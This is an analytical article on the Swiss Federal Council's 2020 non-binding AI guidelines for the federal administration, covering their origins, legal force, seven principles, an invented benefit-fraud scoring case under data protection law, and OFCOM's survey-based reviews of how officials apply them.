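# The Swiss Federal Council's 2020 Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation

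## Where the guidelines came from and what standing they have

The *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* are seven principles that the Swiss government adopted on 25 November 2020. They guide the national administration when it uses artificial intelligence (AI), writes rules about it or negotiates about it abroad. The principles take up three pages, followed by two annexes, and carry no penalties. Switzerland had no general AI statute when they appeared and still had none in February 2025, when the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) reviewed the options for one in its *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

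The Federal Council is Switzerland's government and highest executive authority, and its seven members make decisions together. The federal administration is below it and consists of the departments, their offices, and the Federal Chancellery, which is the government's staff office. The cantons and communes run their own administrations. Under the *Regierungs- und Verwaltungsorganisationsgesetz*, the act that organises the government and administration, federal legislation can also assign administrative tasks to organisations and persons outside the federal administration.

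### The working group of 2018 and its report

On 5 September 2018 the Federal Council updated "Digital Switzerland", its umbrella strategy for digital policy, and made AI one of the main new themes. It told the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research to set up an interdepartmental working group by the end of the year. The department's State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI, or SBFI in German) chaired the group. Its sixteen members were officials, including some from customs, statistics, justice, finance, foreign affairs and arms procurement, and two from OFCOM. Their main task was to exchange knowledge and help Switzerland take a consistent position in international bodies. They also had to report to the Federal Council by autumn 2019.

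That report, SBFI's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"), came out on 13 December 2019. It covers seventeen policy areas, including farming and the courts, and the office responsible for each area handled that part.

The group began by describing AI systems through four features rather than defining AI. Its members wrote that no definition is generally accepted, and that definitions modelled on human intelligence only move the difficulty to the word "intelligence". In their description, AI systems analyse data whose volume and complexity other technologies cannot handle, make predictions that can serve as a basis for decisions, thereby imitate abilities that people associate with human cognition, and on that basis act largely on their own. Each feature also appears to some degree in ordinary software, but the combination is new.

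This choice shaped much of what followed. If AI has no firm boundary, a statute about "AI" has no clear scope, so it makes more sense to regulate how people use the systems. The group's examples support this approach. A song recommendation that cannot be explained harms nobody, but when a program rates a suspect as likely to reoffend and the rating cannot be explained, the suspect's basic rights are at stake. A single standard of explanation would be too strict for song recommendations or too lax for ratings of suspects.

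The group then argued that Swiss law already covered most of these uses, because its main principles were written without reference to any technology. For example, Swiss law treats a robot as a thing, so a person or company is liable for any damage it causes, even if it was running without direct supervision. The group saw no gap in the liability rules for the time being, and no need for fundamental changes to the legal framework. The responsible offices were to adjust rules sector by sector where necessary.

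The working group gave three reasons for this technology-neutral regulation, meaning rules that apply to an activity whatever technology people use for it:

- It is flexible, which matters when legislators cannot foresee where a technology is going.
- It does not favour one competitor's technology over another's.
- It softens the problem that lawmaking tends to trail behind technical progress.

The third reason is the weakest, and the report itself contains evidence against it. In discussing liability, the group noted that motor vehicles, nuclear energy and genetically modified organisms had each brought new dangers. Each time, the legislature responded with a strict liability rule for that technology, under which someone pays for the damage without having been at fault. These examples suggest that Swiss practice has been to rely on general law until a technology proves dangerous enough to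 need a law of its own. A general rule avoids the lag only if it happens to cover the new harm. The group allowed for exceptions and warned that its assessment could change quickly.

In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a new review of the need for AI legislation. The Federal Office of Justice, the government's legal service, carried out the legal part. In its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the office noted that the situation had changed greatly since 2019. It found that existing law still applied in full to AI but would need additions to address the challenges of AI.

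### Why guidelines

The argument against a general AI law was in effect also an argument against treating AI as a separate policy field. The working group called AI an essential part of digitalisation rather than an isolated technology, and wanted the departments' measures folded into the "Digital Switzerland" strategy. This approach left no obvious place for a separate national AI strategy. But it also left seventeen policy areas to many different offices, with little to keep them consistent.

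Most of the work the group identified could go on under existing responsibilities, but it singled out four matters that could not. Two were a study of how international rules on AI come about and when they amount to international law, and the influence of online intermediaries on public opinion. The group also asked for a feasibility study of a shared contact point or competence network for AI in the administration, and recommended that SERI work with OFCOM to draw up "strategic guidelines" and submit them by spring 2020.

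The group argued for guidelines in only a few lines. It said that the technology was moving fast and public debate was broad, so the federal level needed strategic guidelines, which SERI should derive from the report. It did not compare guidelines with an ordinance or a binding directive there. In its principles on fundamental rights, the group wrote that where AI touches such rights, one has to ask whether the state must enact minimum rules and set up controls or whether ethical or technical guidelines will do, but it left that question open. The choice of soft law (guidance that a public body issues without making it legally enforceable) therefore followed from the general reluctance to legislate more than from any finding that soft law would work.

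The Federal Council took up the recommendation and gave the mandate to the economics department, which was to work with the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (OFCOM's parent department) and with the working group. SERI led the drafting. In a footnote to the adopted text the Federal Council acknowledged four outside sources:

- the AI principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, from May 2019;
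- a Council of Europe recommendation of April 2020 on how algorithmic systems affect human rights;
- the European Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020;
- the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI by an expert group that the Commission had set up.

Two of the four sources are later than the working group's 2019 report, so the drafters did more than condense that report. The Federal Office of Justice classes the OECD and Council of Europe texts as soft law, but adds that such texts matter because they reflect a degree of international consensus. The white paper, by contrast, was a step toward binding legislation, the EU's AI Act. The Swiss drafters used its ideas but did not put them into a statute.

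The Federal Council adopted the guidelines on 25 November 2020, some months later than the working group had proposed. It also dissolved the group, whose task it considered complete.

### Who has to follow them, and when

The guidelines address federal agencies and "external partners entrusted with governmental tasks", which is the fringe of outside bodies described above. The Federal Council named four occasions on which these addressees should consult them:

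- when they develop AI strategies for a particular sector;
- when they introduce or adapt rules for sectors that AI affects;
- when they develop or use AI systems within the federal administration;
- when they help to shape international rules on AI.

Only the third of these is about the state as a user of AI. The other three concern the state as planner, lawmaker and negotiator. Their inclusion fits the working group's original request for guidelines on "AI-relevant policy" better than it fits the subtitle of the adopted text, a frame of reference "on the use of AI within the Federal Administration". The guidelines contain a code of conduct for officials, but also a good deal of general policy.

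The guidelines are not addressed to private companies or to researchers working on their own account. OFCOM's *Monitoring of the "Artificial Intelligence" Guidelines for the Confederation* (2022), the first review of the guidelines, records this limit. The text does include some expectations of outsiders. For example, an annex on education and research calls on universities to write their own AI guidelines, but they have no duty under the document to do so. The guidelines can also affect companies indirectly. If a federal office follows them in drafting a rule for medical devices, for instance, the finished rule binds manufacturers by its own legal force. A company that builds a system for a federal office may also encounter the guidelines as that office's requirements.

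The guidelines also do not generally cover the cantons, which may be the larger gap for people living in Switzerland. Education is mainly a cantonal matter, and the Federal Office of Justice points out that cantonal and communal bodies process personal data largely under cantonal law. A cantonal authority that buys an AI system therefore falls outside the guidelines, unless it is carrying out a task that the Confederation has entrusted to it.

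### How binding they are

The Federal Council describes the guidelines both as guidance and as requirements. In the opening chapter it calls them a "general frame of reference" that is "intended to provide guidance". One page later it says they "must be observed", in addition to the Federal Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but then adds that they apply "to varying degrees", depending on the context in which an agency means to use AI. SERI used the firmest wording, writing on its website that the guidelines "must be adhered to" on the four occasions.

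The German title suggests the softer reading. Its term for "frame of reference" is *Orientierungsrahmen*, literally a framework for finding one's bearings. In the "Digital Switzerland" strategy for 2025, the Federal Council (Bundesrat, 2025) made the strategy *verbindlich*, or binding, for the federal administration and offered it to everyone else as an *Orientierungsrahmen*. This later document cannot settle what the term meant in 2020, but it does show that in federal usage the two words mark different levels of obligation, and that the guidelines carry the lower one. The guidelines' entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, which the Swiss contact point supplied, lists them as "Non-binding" (OECD, *Guidelines on AI*, 2025).

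The Federal Office of Justice's analysis sets out tests that can be applied to the guidelines, although the Office wrote them for other purposes and did not rule on the guidelines themselves.

One limit on the guidelines comes from Article 164 of the Constitution, which requires all important legal rules to take the form of a federal statute. These include the basic provisions on people's rights and duties and on limits to constitutional rights. Parliament passes statutes, but the Federal Council adopted the guidelines alone, so they cannot create such rights or duties. The Federal Office of Justice doubted that directives or circulars could suffice to regulate AI in the private sector, since obligations that affect economic freedom generally need a statutory basis.

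A person can invoke a treaty provision directly in court only if it is unconditional and clear enough to decide a concrete case. Provisions that only set goals for the state need further legislation before individuals can rely on them. The guidelines are not a treaty, but they would fail this test even if their origin were no obstacle. They hold "to varying degrees", so they are not unconditional, and much of the text consists of aims, such as well-being or international influence, from which no judge could derive a ruling.

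The phrase "must be observed" most plausibly creates an obligation within the administrative hierarchy. The Federal Council heads the administration and can tell its offices how to do their work, so an office that disregarded the guidelines altogether would be disregarding a decision of its own government. This obligation is real but weak, and offices owe it to the Federal Council, not to the public. Because the guidelines apply to varying degrees and nobody is named to set the degree, each office largely decides for itself how far they apply to its work.

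The guidelines lack three things that would give the obligation force: a sanction for agencies that ignore them; a supervisor with the power to inspect a system, demand documents or stop a project; and a right that citizens can invoke. Someone who believes that a federal office has treated them unfairly with an AI system cannot base an appeal on the guidelines. They would have to rely on the Constitution, data protection law or the statute that governs the office's work, all of which apply regardless of the guidelines. The second annex lists such laws at length. The guidelines therefore add little protection for someone whose legal rights an office has already violated. If they make a difference, they must do so earlier, while officials are still planning a system or drafting a rule.

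The Federal Council had firmer instruments available for the administration itself. The Federal Chancellery's later AI sub-strategy, *Strategie Einsatz von KI-Systemen in der Bundesverwaltung*, rests on an article of a federal ordinance and covers every AI system in the administration. The constitutional obstacle to binding companies by decree therefore does not explain why the Federal Council did not bind its own offices more firmly in 2020.

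### The review mandate

The guidelines provide for review instead of a supervisor. In the last chapter, the Federal Council made each agency responsible for monitoring AI advances in its own field, with the guidelines as the common reference. It also required that the guidelines remain "relevant and applicable" and called for regular assessment of how agencies apply them, in line with the "Digital Switzerland" strategy and the foreign ministry's digital strategy for 2021–2024. The chapter does not specify how often these assessments should take place or which office should conduct them.

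In a separate mandate, the Federal Council charged OFCOM with monitoring the guidelines in cooperation with the agencies concerned. According to OFCOM, this is to happen every two years. It carried out the first evaluation in 2022 and announced the next for 2024. The task was to find out whether officials apply the guidelines and whether the text needs amending, not whether a given AI system complies. OFCOM was not a detached reviewer, since two of its officials had sat on the working group and the 2019 report had named it as SERI's partner in the drafting. It gathered evidence through an online survey of the federal administration, whose own conduct was being evaluated.

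## What the seven guidelines ask

Guidelines 1, 3, 4 and 5 cover how an office should design, explain and take responsibility for AI systems. Guidelines 2, 6 and 7 set aims for Swiss policy at home and abroad, so an office could run an AI system for years without these three applying to its work.

The English text uses both "must" and "should", but "should" is weak evidence that the Federal Council meant to leave offices a choice. English is not an official language of Switzerland, and the French version, the Conseil fédéral's *« Intelligence artificielle »* (copy of 2024), uses forms of *devoir* ("must") in many places where the English has "should".

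### The guidelines on AI systems

Guideline 1, "Putting people first", opens with aims too general for an official to check off. Human dignity and the common good "should be paramount", and AI should improve the quality of life and create equal opportunities. The requirements that follow are firmer. Offices must provide technical and organisational safeguards to protect individuals and groups from discrimination. They must use balanced, high-quality data or make up for its faults in some other way, and they must design their systems to protect privacy by default. The Federal Council did not define "balanced", which could mean that a data set mirrors the whole population, mirrors the people who apply for a certain benefit, or contains equal numbers from each group.

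The same guideline uses the phrase "ethics by design", modeled on "privacy by design", the idea that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start instead of adding it at the end. Fundamental rights and ethical considerations "must" enter into the design and use of AI in the same way. Engineers know what privacy by design requires because it is backed by a list of legal principles, such as collecting data only for a specific purpose and deleting it once it is no longer needed for that purpose, but the Federal Council supplied no comparable list for ethics.

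AI applications "likely to affect fundamental rights" should also have an impact assessment, a study of the harm a project could do and how to prevent it. Continuous monitoring and suitable controls should accompany the assessment, especially if the system keeps learning. A footnote lists three existing procedures as models: the regulatory impact assessment, the equality impact assessment and the data protection impact assessment. The first two are designed for proposed rules, not software, so an official could use the third as a template but would have to adapt the others considerably. The Federal Council did not say who should read the finished assessment or what should happen if the result is bad.

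Guideline 3 covers transparency, traceability and explainability. The Federal Council calls all three basic requirements for trustworthy AI but does not distinguish them. The Federal Statistical Office (BFS) distinguishes them in a data science checklist. Under the checklist, work is transparent if the office discloses its data sources and methods, traceable if others can use the documentation to follow, check and correct the work, and explainable if the office describes it in terms that are easy to understand.

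People should be able to tell when a decision is based on AI and when they are dealing with an AI system. Offices should disclose what a system is for and how it works. They should also disclose its training data, but only "within the framework of legal obligations", which an office could take to mean no more than the law already requires.

The guideline then sets separate standards for the people affected by a decision, who should be able to trace it, and for experts, who must be able to verify how the process works. A system can meet one standard without meeting the other. An applicant who learns that an undeclared second income led to a refusal can trace the decision, but no expert could verify the system from that explanation alone. With the code, the training data and the logs, an auditor might verify the system thoroughly and still be unable to explain the decision in a way the applicant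 would understand. The Federal Council did not specify how detailed the information for either group should be. It also included people affected only indirectly, who could be a very large group.

It conceded, however, that "for some AI methods, traceability is a fundamental challenge". The Federal Office of Justice later explained why in its legal analysis, *Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l'état des lieux* (French version, 2024). When people write a program's rules, an official can set out the steps that led to a result. But a machine-learning system forms its own rule from correlations it finds in huge amounts of data, and often nobody can say which facts decided a particular case.

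The Federal Council did not say what should follow from its concession. An office might conclude that it should avoid such methods where people's rights are at stake, or that it may use them if it tests them more. In 2024, the Federal Office of Justice suggested something like the second course, with detailed documentation and regular audits and tests. It also found that Swiss transparency rules for the public sector did not meet the standard of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

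Guideline 4, on accountability, consists of two sentences. Liability "must be clearly defined", so that people can establish responsibility after damage, an accident or a breach of the law, and "it must not be possible to delegate responsibility to machines". The wording is as firm as any in the document, and the second sentence rules out the excuse that the computer decided. But the guideline does not explain how to divide responsibility among a supplier, a data team, a project manager and the official who acts on the output, all of whom may have contributed to a bad result. It also does not address the case of an official who formally decides but in practice approves whatever the system recommends.

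Under guideline 5, AI systems must be safe, robust and resilient, and must not be open to misuse. Offices should rely on decentralised networked systems "where appropriate". They can identify risks early by tracking a system's effects. A footnote refers them to the national strategies on critical infrastructure and cyber risks. The guideline contains no error rate, test or technical standard for judging whether a system is safe enough.

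The English and French versions of guideline 5 also differ in substance. In English, safeguards must prevent "serious misuse", but in French they must prevent *erreurs de décision graves* (serious errors of decision). A system can make such errors even when everyone uses it as its designers intended.

### The guidelines on policy

Guideline 2 is the longest of the seven. The Confederation must continue to provide the "best possible regulatory conditions" for AI, and Switzerland should try to become a leader in AI research, development and application. The guideline relies on familiar tools of Swiss economic policy, including technology-neutral regulation, free choice of technology for companies and researchers, and fewer obstacles to research where possible. Its standard is the 2030 Agenda, the United Nations' programme for sustainable development. The Federal Council called for a "balanced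 regulatory approach" but did not say what should take priority if the best conditions for companies are not the best for the people whom guideline 1 puts first, so an official drafting a rule for one sector can find support in the document for either a strict rule or a light one.

Guidelines 6 and 7 are mainly for diplomats. Switzerland should remain active in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and must monitor developments in the EU and NATO, neither of which it belongs to. It should defend its interests and values and work to ensure that AI also meets existing international standards on human rights and responsible business conduct.

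Under guideline 7, Switzerland should work to include companies, civil society and experts alongside governments in decisions on AI governance, and to include developing countries. The Federal Council openly stated its national interest in this, which is to strengthen Geneva as a centre of digital governance. Neither guideline specifies which rules a negotiator should support, so a Swiss delegation could follow both guidelines while backing either a strict treaty or a loose one.

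### The annexes

Annex 1 applies the approach of guideline 2 to education, research and innovation. The Confederation does not prescribe technologies and largely refrains from promoting particular ones. Universities, researchers and companies choose their own, but should prefer open AI systems where possible. The annex also lists subjects for research: the foundations of AI, its legal and ethical norms, how people work with it, and public acceptance. The English version misleadingly states that the core methods of AI "must be open", while the French states only that central questions of method remain unsettled.

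Annex 2, a non-exhaustive list of laws that apply regardless of the guidelines, is more useful to an office with a concrete project. On discrimination, it refers to Article 8 of the Constitution, the acts on gender equality and disability, and several human rights treaties. On liability, it lists the Code of Obligations, the Product Liability Act and the Criminal Code, and notes that a person or company is liable for damage caused by a robot only "if the conditions for liability are met". An injured person therefore has someone to sue but must still prove what the relevant act requires.

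The annex also gives an example of a product covered by more than one such law. A toy that connects to the internet falls under the Toy Safety Ordinance, which protects children's health but does not cover the risks of the connection. Parents have to rely on data protection law for privacy.

The rest of the annex summarises the Federal Assembly of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Data Protection* (2020), or FADP, which Parliament had passed two months before the Federal Council adopted the guidelines. The act was not yet in force, and the duties the annex described would not apply for almost three years. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC, 2022) told offices and companies in a guide to the changes that they had until 1 September 2023 to adapt.

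Four parts of the act matter most for AI in the administration:

- Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour.
- Federal bodies need a legal basis to process any personal data. For profiling, for sensitive data such as health records, and for processing that may seriously violate fundamental rights, they need a formal law, meaning an act of Parliament. For profiling and sensitive data, an ordinance is enough if the processing is essential to a task that a formal law requires and its purpose poses no particular risk to fundamental rights.
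- A data protection impact assessment must come first if processing is likely to pose a high risk to someone's personality or fundamental rights. It has to describe the processing, evaluate the risks and set out protective measures. If the risk remains high in spite of these measures, the office must consult the FDPIC, who has two months to object, or three in complex cases.
- An automated individual decision is one that rests exclusively on automated processing and has legal consequences for a person or a considerable adverse effect on them. The office must inform the person and label the decision as automated. The person can normally state their view and ask for a human being to review the decision.

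In *Duty to provide information*, the FDPIC names taxation, healthcare and credit ratings among the areas where automated decisions may occur.

### An invented case: ranking benefit claims

In an invented example, a federal office pays a benefit and wants to detect fraudulent claims. It plans to train a model on past files to score each new claim using the claimant's income, work history, health and family situation. Caseworkers would investigate the highest-scoring claims, and a caseworker would still decide every claim.

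Under Guideline 1, the office should examine its data. The model learns from the fraud that investigators found, which depends on whose claims they checked. If they used to check foreign claimants more often, the files will contain more proven fraud by foreigners even if foreigners cheat no more than anyone else, and the model will direct caseworkers to that group again. The office must correct for this, for example by also checking a random sample of claims and comparing the results. If it accepts that a ranking is likely to affect fundamental rights, it should also carry out an impact assessment.

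Under guideline 3, the office should tell claimants that it uses a model, for what purpose, and roughly how the model works. The office has a reason to withhold some details, because claimants who know exactly which answers raise the score can avoid giving them. The guideline leaves some room for withholding them, since it requires disclosure to be "responsible and legally compliant". A claimant under investigation should be able to find out why, and experts must be able to check the model. Under guideline 4, the office has to decide who is accountable for a wrongful investigation before one happens, and a caseworker cannot use the score to avoid responsibility.

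Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 60 of these are among the 500 claims with the highest scores. Caseworkers who investigate those 500 will find fraud in 12% of them, compared with 1% in a random selection. They will also investigate 440 honest people and miss 40 fraudulent claims. Guideline 5 gives the office reason to track these figures, but no way to decide whether 440 is too many.

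The FADP is a harder obstacle. The score evaluates a claimant's reliability and economic situation, so the ranking is almost certainly profiling, and the health data are sensitive however the model uses them. Profiling and the processing of sensitive data each normally require a formal law. According to the *Gesetzgebungsleitfaden Datenschutz* (2022), the justice department's (EJPD) guide for lawyers who draft such provisions, this law must expressly provide for profiling or describe it adequately, and state at least the purpose of the profiling and the categories of data. Claimants should also be able to recognise which of their characteristics the office evaluates. A general clause on combating abuse would probably not be enough.

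Without such a law, the office would have to wait for Parliament or find an exception. An ordinance would probably not be enough, since a search for fraudsters poses obvious risks to the people it singles out. The Federal Council can authorise a pilot trial if a formal law already covers the underlying task and a test phase is essential. The office must end the trial if the new legal basis is not in force within five years.

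The office would also need a data protection impact assessment, because the act treats large-scale processing of sensitive data as high-risk. Under the Data Protection Ordinance, the office has to notify the FDPIC as soon as it decides to develop or approve the project.

The rules on automated decisions, by contrast, would not apply, because a caseworker decides. In a similar example from the EJPD, a fully automatic tax assessment is an automated decision, but an assessment by an official whose software points out possible inconsistencies in the tax return is not. The Federal Office of Justice adds that this holds even if the AI's support is very important to the decision. The rules would probably apply if the system itself suspended payment on the highest-ranked claims, since no human would have taken that step.

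EU law may be changing what counts as an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively. The Federal Office of Justice noted only that the ruling's effects in Switzerland deserve attention.

Claimants can still ask about the ranking. According to the EJPD, people subject to profiling by a federal body must be able to obtain enough information to understand its logic. But they get this information only if they ask, and they may not know the ranking exists. The FADP obliges offices to inform people when collecting their personal data, unless the law requires the processing. A law that required the ranking would therefore also free the office from informing each claimant about it. The legal scholar Bertil Cottier, whom the EJPD quotes,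 considers federal authorities' weaker duty to inform people a major step backwards.

Guideline 3 adds something to the law here. It covers "AI-based" decisions, a term broad enough to include a ranking that guides a caseworker, and it calls for disclosure even if no claimant has asked. The demands that experts be able to verify the model and that monitoring continue after the launch also go further than the FADP. Guideline 1 adds a little on balanced data. The act requires accurate data, but accurate records of past investigations can still be lopsided. The constitutional ban on discrimination applies to the result in any case. For this project, the guidelines' impact assessment largely duplicates the one in the act. It would matter more for a system that affects fundamental rights without processing personal data, because the FADP does not cover such systems. Guideline 4 hardly adds anything,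 since the act already makes the office responsible for its data processing and general law covers liability.

### Whether two officials would agree

Two officials in this office who want to follow the guidelines could both read guideline 3 correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The office can choose a neural network, which finds the 60 frauds but produces scores that can't be explained, or a simple points system, which finds 45 and produces scores that can. The first official prefers the network because the Federal Council acknowledged that some methods are hard to trace, the guidelines apply "to varying degrees", and a caseworker looks at every file anyway. The second prefers the points system because traceability is a basic requirement for trustworthy AI and matters most where decisions may be ethically questionable.

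They could also disagree about whether to tell claimants. The decision to investigate is AI-based, so the office should disclose it if it counts as a decision. If only the caseworker's decision counts, the office has nothing to disclose, because that decision is arguably not AI-based.

Differences between the language versions make this worse. In the English version, people should recognise their "interaction with AI systems", whereas the French refers to interaction *between* several AI systems, which has nothing to do with claimants. On impact assessments, the English has "should", the French has *doivent* ("must") and the German has *sollen*, which can mean either. In the footnote, the English is stricter than the French. Offices should use all three existing procedures as their frame of reference in the English version, but in the French they may draw on them by analogy.

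Neither official could read the guidelines as permitting discrimination or allowing nobody to be responsible for the model. The FADP also contains vague wording, and lawyers can argue about what it means by "high risk". But the act gives examples of high risk, the FDPIC can object to a project, and a claimant can challenge unlawful processing, whereas nobody can give the two officials a ruling on guideline 3.

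The EJPD reached a similar view of the guidelines as a whole. It notes in its guide that they put people at the centre and discuss the legal framework for fundamental rights, but supply no criteria that legislation could implement. This is a serious shortcoming because the Federal Council also meant the guidelines for officials who write rules for particular sectors. A project team needs less precision and can still use guidelines 1, 3, 4 and 5 as a list of questions to answer before building.

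## What federal officials reported in the surveys

OFCOM ran the online survey for its first review in the third quarter of 2022 and dated the report 9 December. It invited all federal administration employees who worked on AI, either by using it or by dealing with rules for it. Where possible, it wanted one consolidated answer per agency, but individual employees could respond in addition or instead. It received 50 responses, 14 of them consolidated answers from agencies. The results may therefore count some officials twice, in their agency's answer and in their own.

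### High awareness, moderate use

All but a small minority of respondents had heard of the guidelines before. Most considered them useful or very useful, mainly because they give the administration a common frame of reference. Respondents applied guideline 3 (transparency) most often, followed by guideline 1 (putting people first), and they considered guidelines 3, 4 and 5 particularly relevant. Guidelines 1, 3, 4 and 5 are the four that deal with AI systems rather than Swiss policy. The vast majority saw no need to amend the text, and everyone who used it thought it was up to date.

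The figure for actual use is much lower. In the body of the report, OFCOM wrote that a "relatively low number" of employees, around half of the respondents, actively used the guidelines. It left this figure out of the executive summary, where it wrote that employees who work on AI take the guidelines into account and apply them. The web page presenting the review, OFCOM's *First evaluation of the guidelines on artificial intelligence* (2025), opens with the statement that the guidelines "are used and are still relevant".

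The summary has some support in the body, because OFCOM also found that the vast majority of people directly involved with AI apply the guidelines. But OFCOM did not publish how many people were in this group. If half of the 50 respondents used the guidelines, and "vast majority" means nine in ten, the group had at most about 28 members.

OFCOM attributed the low use to the small number of AI projects in the administration, many of them at an early stage, rather than to any fault in the guidelines. The federal project list at the time gives this explanation some support. It consisted mainly of tools for efficiency, such as image recognition, plausibility checks and chatbots, and many were still trials. The named examples included an automated pollen monitoring network and a mapping project that detects changes in land use, neither of which raises many questions about fundamental rights.

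OFCOM's explanation works less well for officials who write rules. OFCOM had invited only people who worked on AI, and those who plan a strategy, draft a rule or prepare for a negotiation are supposed to consult the guidelines even if their office has no AI project. The explanation does not account for a lawyer who works on AI rules without using the guidelines, and OFCOM published no breakdown showing how many such people responded.

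### What fifty responses can show

The 50 responses came from a self-selected group, and OFCOM did not publish a response rate. Even in a random sample of 50, a reported share of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 64%. That margin does not account for self-selection.

People who know a document are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 200 officials work on AI and 60 of them know the guidelines. If 40 of those 60 respond but only 10 of the other 140 do, OFCOM would find that 80% of its 50 respondents know the guidelines, when the true share among the 200 officials is 30%. The real distortion may have been much smaller, but the published figures are not enough to estimate it. The consolidated answers only partly correct this, since the person who fills in the form for an agency is probably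 the one who knows most about AI policy there.

The answers are also self-reports, and OFCOM did not inspect any systems or project files to check them. An official who said they applied guideline 3 may have redesigned a system so that the people affected can understand it, or may have read the guideline once and concluded that the project already complied. Respondents had a reason to answer favourably, since they were telling a federal office whether they followed a decision of their own government.

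The survey is better evidence where its results go against these biases. If officials who used the guidelines were more likely to respond, and respondents tended to exaggerate their use, probably fewer than half of all officials who work on AI used them. The criticisms also deserve more weight than the praise. An official who explains why a guideline does not work for a certain kind of system may be right even if nobody else mentioned it.

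### The criticisms and OFCOM's reply

Respondents generally wanted the guidelines to be more accessible, and some wanted them to be more precise. Suggestions included a checklist, for example for evaluating the consequences of decisions made with algorithms, and a questionnaire to screen for risks, particularly safety risks. These suggestions are compatible with the majority's view that the text needs no amendment, because a checklist could supplement the guidelines without changing them.

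Other comments concerned guideline 3, which respondents used most. They considered it of little use, or very difficult to implement, for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and often produces results that can't be traced. The Federal Council had acknowledged this in the guideline itself. Some agencies also can't always be fully transparent because they work with sensitive data.

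One respondent said the guidelines could be more useful if they had a binding element or sanctions. Another criticism was that they do not apply to private companies or researchers.

OFCOM responded to the complaint about abstraction that general wording remains valid when the technology changes and covers every type of AI project, although it admitted that such wording can also make the guidelines difficult to apply. This is correct, but a text that specifies very little can hardly become outdated, so the fact that every user considered the guidelines up to date is weak evidence of their quality. OFCOM's argument is also not a reason to reject a separate checklist. A checklist would need occasional revision, but OFCOM already had a mandate to review the guidelines every two years and could have revised it then.

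Another reason OFCOM gave for not revising the guidelines was that the EU and the Council of Europe were still negotiating their AI rules and had not yet approved any that would require an update. It proposed more discussion instead, partly in the administrative committee of the Plateforme Tripartite, a national forum on digital policy open to anyone in Switzerland, and partly in the federal competence network for AI. A group of legal specialists who support both bodies would apply the guidelines to legal requirements in AI projects.

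### The later reviews

Officials answered the first survey in the third quarter of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so it was too early to test whether the guidelines suited chatbots like ChatGPT. The review planned for 2024 was OFCOM's first opportunity to ask about the guidelines after chatbots had become everyday tools. By the end of that year, the EU had adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe its AI convention, so OFCOM could no longer argue that there were no new rules to take into account.

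OFCOM does not appear to have published the 2024 review. Its web page about the first review, dated February 2025, still described the next assessment as "planned for 2024". Public information about the second review comes from the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK). Its *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) reports that OFCOM checked in 2022 and 2024 whether the guidelines were being applied and were still up to date. According to the audit, officials knew the guidelines well and applied them, and OFCOM's two monitoring reports had identified no weaknesses. The audit also notes criticism that the guidelines were worded too generally to regulate the design of specific projects more than to a limited extent.

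The evidence for a review in 2024 is thin. The auditors referred to "the survey" in the singular, so OFCOM may have questioned officials again in 2024 or relied on the answers from 2022. They gave no number of respondents, and their timeline of federal AI initiatives includes the December 2022 report but no second one. Still, the review very probably took place, because OFCOM attended the audit's closing meeting and did not dispute the auditors' account of its reviews in its written comments, where it asked for more attention to the data behind AI systems.

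Respondents wanted a risk questionnaire, but the SFAO, which did its fieldwork in February and March 2025, found that the administration still had no risk assessment designed specifically for AI projects.

OFCOM published more detail about another survey from 2024, on regulation. For *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), OFCOM (BAKOM in German) asked 66 federal bodies what AI rules they had or were planning. Of these, 41 answered (62%), and OFCOM published the questions and the list of bodies. Readers can't tell how many bodies did not answer for the 2022 review.

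Eighty percent of the respondents thought that regulating AI purely sector by sector was not enough. They argued that some sectors would not get their rules in time, that these rules might diverge, and that a common approach would make better use of staff and expertise. The survey was not about the guidelines, but the result is awkward for the 2019 working group that proposed them, because the group wanted each office to adjust the rules for its own sector.

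A third review of the guidelines would have been due in 2026, but OFCOM does not appear to have published one by early December. It did survey the federal bodies again, but this was another survey about regulation, for a report on AI measures in each sector. The Federal Council discussed that report in October 2026.

### The cases OFCOM cited

In its 2022 report, OFCOM also gave examples of the guidelines in use. These could be better evidence of an effect than the survey figures, because readers can check whether the guidelines came first and whether the outcome would have been different without them.

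The first example is the revision of the Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed two months before the Federal Council adopted the guidelines. OFCOM described the revision as an application of guidelines 1 and 3, and pointed to the act's impact assessment and its duty to inform people about automated decisions. Given the dates, these duties cannot be a result of the guidelines. Any influence is more likely to have gone from the act to the guidelines, which summarize the act in their annex. Officials may have had the guidelines in mind when they prepared to apply the act, but OFCOM did not name anything they did differently as a result.

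In the second, stronger example, officials were planning an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, to determine whether a person counts as employed or self-employed under social insurance law. They were still assessing whether to use AI in it. The system was to disclose the main criteria to its users, in line with guideline 3. The final decision was to remain with the compensation office, the body that runs old-age and survivors' insurance. The project's conditions ruled out delegating that decision to a machine, which is almost the wording of guideline 4. The guidelines could realistically influence choices like this, made before a system is built.

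Even so, the officials had other reasons for this choice. The revised data protection act, which was about to come into force, attaches special duties to decisions made entirely by a machine, and a project team can avoid those duties by leaving the decision to a person. Disclosing the criteria is also fairly easy in an expert system, because people wrote the rules. To show that the guidelines made the difference, OFCOM would have needed evidence such as an earlier project plan in which the machine decided, or an official's account of what changed and why. It is also unclear from the example whether caseworkers would examine the system's suggestions or simply approve them.

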